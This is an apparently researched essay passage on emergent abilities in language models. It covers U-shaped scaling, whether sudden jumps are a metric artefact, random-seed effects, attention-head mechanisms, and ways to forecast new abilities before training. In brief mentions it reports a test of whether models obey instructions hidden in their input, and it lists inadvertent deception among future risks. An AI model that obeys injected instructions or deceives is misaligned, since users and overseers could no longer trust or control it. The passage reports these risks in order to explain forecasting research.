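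They suggest that such tasks contain a true task and a distractor. In the "glib" example, the true task is to repeat the sentence and the distractor is to complete the proverb. In another of the four, the true task is to say whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, and the distractor is to judge the bet by its outcome. The smallest PaLM model got 47% of these right, about the same as guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model got 20%, and the largest got 88%.

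In a second CS25 lecture, in 2024, Wei split the "glib" task into three skills: repeating text, correcting a quotation and following an instruction. Wei and Chung's *Jason Wei & Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI* records his explanation. All the models can repeat text, the middle one has also learned to correct the quotation, and only the largest can follow the instruction as well. None of the skills gets worse with size, yet the combined score falls and recovers. (Wei sketched these curves for illustration and did not measure the skills separately.)

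The metric alone cannot produce such a fall. The contest's tasks had two answer options, and the model's answer was the one with the higher probability. If the probability of the correct option had risen steadily with size on every question, no question could have gone from right to wrong. On some questions, that probability must have fallen for a while as models grew. This is good evidence that extrapolation can fail, but it does not show that the recovery is sudden, since two gradual trends in opposite directions could produce the same curve.

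The shape also depends on the prompt. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy on the betting task rose steadily with model size. Performance also does not always recover after it falls. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that on one contest task, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its input, performance first improved with size and then got worse.

### Evidence of changes inside models

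In the 2024 lecture, Wei returned to the contrast between smooth overall loss and sudden gains on single tasks. He said large models already do almost perfectly on grammar, so most further improvement has to come from harder tasks such as maths. When someone asked about the "mirage" paper, Wei encouraged the audience to read it and decide for themselves, but said he thought the abilities were real.

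Everyone in this dispute accepts that large models can add numbers that small ones can't. It is harder to tell whether models acquire such a skill in one step, and a few researchers have tried to find out using evidence other than test scores.

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, argues that models below a certain size cannot do some tasks. One such task is following a chain of references, such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b", to find the value of c. Under simplifying assumptions about how information moves through a transformer, he proves that a chain of $D$ steps needs at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers. Five steps need at least three layers, so a two-layer model fails under any metric. Muşat calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It refutes the idea that metrics explain every possible jump. But the smallest GPT-3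 model already has 12 layers, enough by this formula for chains of more than 200,000 steps, so the bound cannot explain the jumps Wei plotted.

Another approach is to train the same model many times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, models with the same design and training data split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

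Because of this split, the shape of a scaling plot can depend on the random seeds. Researchers usually train one model at each size. If they happen to draw a failure at one size and a success at the next, they see a jump, while other seeds give a smooth line. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of successful runs rose gradually over the range where the most common result jumped from failure to success. No single-layer model succeeded, so there was a true minimum, but the jump in the most common result came at larger sizes. The jump in a single curve can therefore be real for those particular models and still be a poor guide to the size at which the skill first becomes possible.

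The models still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous metric, so exact match did not create the split. They saw the same with a real language model, Qwen2.5, after randomly resetting its final layers and training it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. Of 80 versions of the 500-million-parameter model, some scored near zero and others at 25% or above, and their losses were split as well. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or better. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so much of this difference was only in whether the models answered in the required format, which makes the result weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

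Random variation between runs can also produce a U-shaped average. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size over which average accuracy fell because larger models succeeded less often, even though the average among successful runs kept rising. Some published U-shaped curves might have this cause, but a plot with one model per size cannot show whether they do.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when it acquires a skill. They used Pythia, a family of language models saved at many stages of training, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string of digits. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to do this, but some smaller models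 never did. Larger models learned earlier on average. When a model learned the task, the probability it gave the correct digit stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved stages.

The critics' objection also applies to this plot. Because $p = e^{-\ell}$, the probability can stay near zero for a long time before visibly rising, even if the loss falls steadily from a high value. A further experiment is more convincing. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which determines which earlier tokens the model draws on at a given point. Around the time of the jump, one head began attending to the previous token and another to the earlier copy of the string. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it. Without further training, the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance.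 The metric was the same before and after the change, so the improvement must have come from the attention patterns. However, the models were far smaller than GPT-3, the tasks were very simple, and the jump came during training, not between models of different sizes.

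## Whether new abilities can be forecast

Wei guessed that few people worked on predicting emergent abilities because it was too hard. A method might work for one task and fail on another. Advance warning matters most when a new ability is unwelcome, which is the case that interested Anthropic.

Wei and colleagues discuss such risks in their 2022 paper. Larger models memorise more of their training data, for example, and on one test of social bias they can be more biased when a question is ambiguous. But such trends may not hold for other models or other versions of a test. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, GPT-3 models repeated more falsehoods as they grew. On a multiple-choice version, small Gopher models did no better than guessing, but the largest scored more than 20% above chance. The paper also lists risks that may appear only in future models, such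 as inadvertent deception.

Developers can test a finished model for dangerous abilities, but by then the model exists, and their own staff may be using it or someone may steal it. Good tests and safeguards also take time to build. A forecast made before training would give developers that time, or a reason not to train the model at all. OpenAI has said that a sense of a model's abilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment, in a passage quoted by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

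### Flat curves and moving thresholds

Word in Context shows how badly a flat curve can mislead a forecaster. GPT-3 failed at this task with one example in the prompt, and PaLM later succeeded. Before PaLM, a forecaster would have seen flat performance across eight GPT-3 models spanning a roughly 1,400-fold range of training compute, along with a plausible explanation for it from the GPT-3 developers. With several examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got about 55% of the development questions right, compared with 50% for guessing, but this small gain did not hold up on the test questions and did not seem to come from scale.

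The amount of compute an ability needs also changes from one model family to another. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM took slightly less compute to train than GPT-3 and about half as much as the largest LaMDA. It still scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which both of those models were close to guessing, among them logic-grid puzzles, question answering in Persian and naming a film from a row of emojis. (Above chance is all that Wei and colleagues report here. PaLM had not solved these tasks.)

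Wei's working hypothesis was that PaLM had better training data, including more code and more non-English text. PaLM also splits numbers into single digits, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences because repeatedly training models of this size would cost too much. In the Stanford CS25 lecture, he supported the hypothesis with a much smaller experiment. His team trained small models from scratch and varied only how often certain verbs appeared in the training text. The models made fewer subject-verb agreement errors with verbs that appeared more often.

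Better methods also lower thresholds. Fine-tuning on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. A threshold measured on one model family is therefore unsafe to use as a warning level for the next, which may gain the same ability with less compute.

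### Ability plotted against loss

Loss may be a better guide to a model's abilities than compute. Wei said that people at DeepMind regard parameters and compute as proxies for how good a model is, and would rather measure that directly by how well the model predicts a standard text. He showed a plot of MMLU scores against perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles, where perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. For Gopher and Chinchilla, the plot looked much like the one against compute, because perplexity and compute were closely correlated in those models. He expected the correlation to weaken as smaller models improved.

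In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They saved the models at regular intervals and tested each saved version on 12 tasks. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly scored about the same when their losses were equal.

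On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), models of all three sizes stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then improved gradually. To test whether the metric caused this pattern, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. The improvement below a threshold remained. The Brier score also improved before the threshold, but they do not count that as progress on the task because the score also depends on the wrong options. All-or-nothing scoring therefore does not fully explain the flat stretch on these two tests.

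The threshold has a serious weakness as a forecasting tool because it becomes visible only once some models have passed it. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, each on at most 500 billion tokens, and all 28 stayed near chance on the four hard tasks. A researcher who had only those models could not have found the figure of 2.2. The figure also does not carry over to models from other developers, whose text and tokens differ.

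### The lecture's own forecast

Wei made one forecast with a timeframe. Asked which abilities had not yet emerged, he showed a list of 45 BIG-Bench tasks on which no model beat chance. He said he suspected that most would become emergent in a year or two and that harder benchmarks would be needed. By his definition, becoming emergent means only that large models score above chance. A listener suggested that ChatGPT could already play one of the games on the list, twenty questions, and later in the lecture Wei showed chain-of-thought prompting working on two more of the tasks, "navigate" and multi-step arithmetic.

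Six of the 45 tasks are also in BIG-Bench Hard, for which there are later scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trained with $10^{24}$ FLOPs, well under half of PaLM's compute, reach 70% on BIG-Bench Hard. The average human rater scored 67%, but under different test conditions, so the comparison is rough. In 2025, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones because the best models were scoring close to the maximum on the originals.

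Wei was therefore right that harder tests were needed. An average over 23 tasks cannot confirm the other half of his forecast, since it leaves out most of the 45, but beating chance is a low standard and models have very probably met it on most of the list. He was also extrapolating: he had seen a couple of dozen tasks emerge with each new generation of models and expected this to continue, without saying which would be next.

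### From loss to accuracy

To forecast the score on a particular task, researchers often work in two steps:

1. Train small models, fit a scaling law to their losses and extrapolate it to the large model.
2. Fit a second curve that converts loss into a score on the task, and read off the score at the predicted loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form for the second curve, with $L$ for the loss and three fitted constants:

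$$\text{score} = a\,e^{cL} + b.$$

The best-known early success used a more direct method. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute.

Small errors in the predicted loss can become large errors in the predicted score. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the forecast loss is 0.10 per token. If the tokens are independent, the expected exact-match score is $e^{-20 \times 0.10}$, or 13.5%. If the true loss turns out to be 0.13, the score is $e^{-20 \times 0.13}$, or 7.4%, little more than half the forecast. On a five-token answer, the same error would put the score only 14% below the forecast, so forecasts for long answers need a far more exact prediction of loss.

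How exact can that prediction be? A standard scaling law for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of data is

$$L(N, D) = \epsilon + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that such laws hold even for models with 4 million parameters, provided that researchers search hard for good hyperparameters (the settings, such as the learning rate, that they choose before training). With 4 or 16 settings tried at each size, no law was visible. With 256, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters gave accurate predictions up to 268 million. Much further out, the two fractions shrink and the forecast depends mostly on $\epsilon$, which small models barely pin down. Fits to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data and then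 drifted apart.

Multiple-choice tests add a difficulty, because a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities a model will give the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and a wrong one 0.01, and a larger model gives them 0.05 and 0.06. The larger model is more than twice as likely to produce the correct option, but it gets the question wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely models' scores followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct option correlated with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. When they divided the correct option's probability by the total for all the options, that share fell to 40%, and converting the result to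 right-or-wrong accuracy lowered it further. Using the Brier score did not restore predictability. Switching to that score had made jumps disappear in the "mirage" paper, which three of the same researchers wrote, so a metric can smooth a curve without making it easy to forecast.

The second curve often doesn't fit. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved in the smooth way the method assumes. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to interpret.

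The details of the experiment also mattered. On a test of conversational question answering, one training corpus looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved steadily in one study but not in another that differed in details such as the number of answer options. The 39% figure comes from a single set of models and is not a universal rate, and Lourie and his co-authors acknowledge that better techniques may raise it. For now, a developer has to check that a task scales predictably before trusting a forecast for it.

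### Three methods from 2026

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for signs of progress in models that cannot yet solve a problem. They give the model a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and measure how well it predicts each token. One measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses. A model can get better at predicting the solution even while it still gets every final answer wrong.

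Patel and colleagues tested this on one training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used only the first 80,000 steps to forecast its accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. Their method was the most accurate on five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, it was off by 6.9 points, while the compute forecast was almost exactly right. All ten benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that need little reasoning. On hard reasoning tests, where a warning of emergence would be most useful, they showed that their measures follow smooth curves, but they did not forecast accuracy.

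Zhang and colleagues, who made the BIG-Bench Hard estimate, ask what score a developer can reasonably hope for with a given compute budget. They draw a curve through the 98th percentile of published scores at each level of compute, so about 2% of models should lie above it. They test the curve by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

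That is a forecast forward in time but not in scale, because they tested only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered. Taking compute into account reduced the average error across all six benchmarks only to 2.2 points, from 3.6 for a flat line that ignored it. The method did worst on difficult mathematics, where new models kept scoring above the old curve. In a related analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on these problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data, so a forecast that assumed a stable link between size and mathematical ability would have been wrong by about 90 points.

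Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, uses changes inside the network to predict when a model will learn to continue a repeated sequence. The known precursor to this ability is an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. In a typical run, the precursor appeared 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the training run. Forecast windows 300 steps wide contained the step when the ability appeared in all 15 test runs. Training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps' warning, by which time the change was already under way.

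Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new set-ups, where it was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. He also tried to make it fail by using a language where attending to the previous token is useful for its own sake. There it gave false alarms in all ten models that he had prevented from learning the ability. Combining the precursor with an early improvement in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms. Of the three methods, this is the closest to a real warning of emergence, but it covers only one simple ability in tiny models. It also requires knowing the precursor beforehand, and nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that matter to safety.

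### Averages and untested abilities

Forecasts are more reliable for an average over many tests, because the quirks of individual tasks partly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across their six benchmarks, and only the first rose clearly with compute.

The research group Epoch AI publishes an average of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Even with an accurate forecast of such an index, a developer would not know which new tasks the next model will be able to do.

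Forecasting an ability on a particular task requires a test of that task and some measurement that changes before the test score does, so an ability that nobody has thought to test can't be forecast. Wei and colleagues concede that we probably don't know the full range of tasks that language models can already perform from a few examples, since nobody deliberately trained them to do those tasks. They mention automated searches for harmful behaviour as one response to emergent risks. These searches can find abilities nobody had in mind, but only after a model has been trained.
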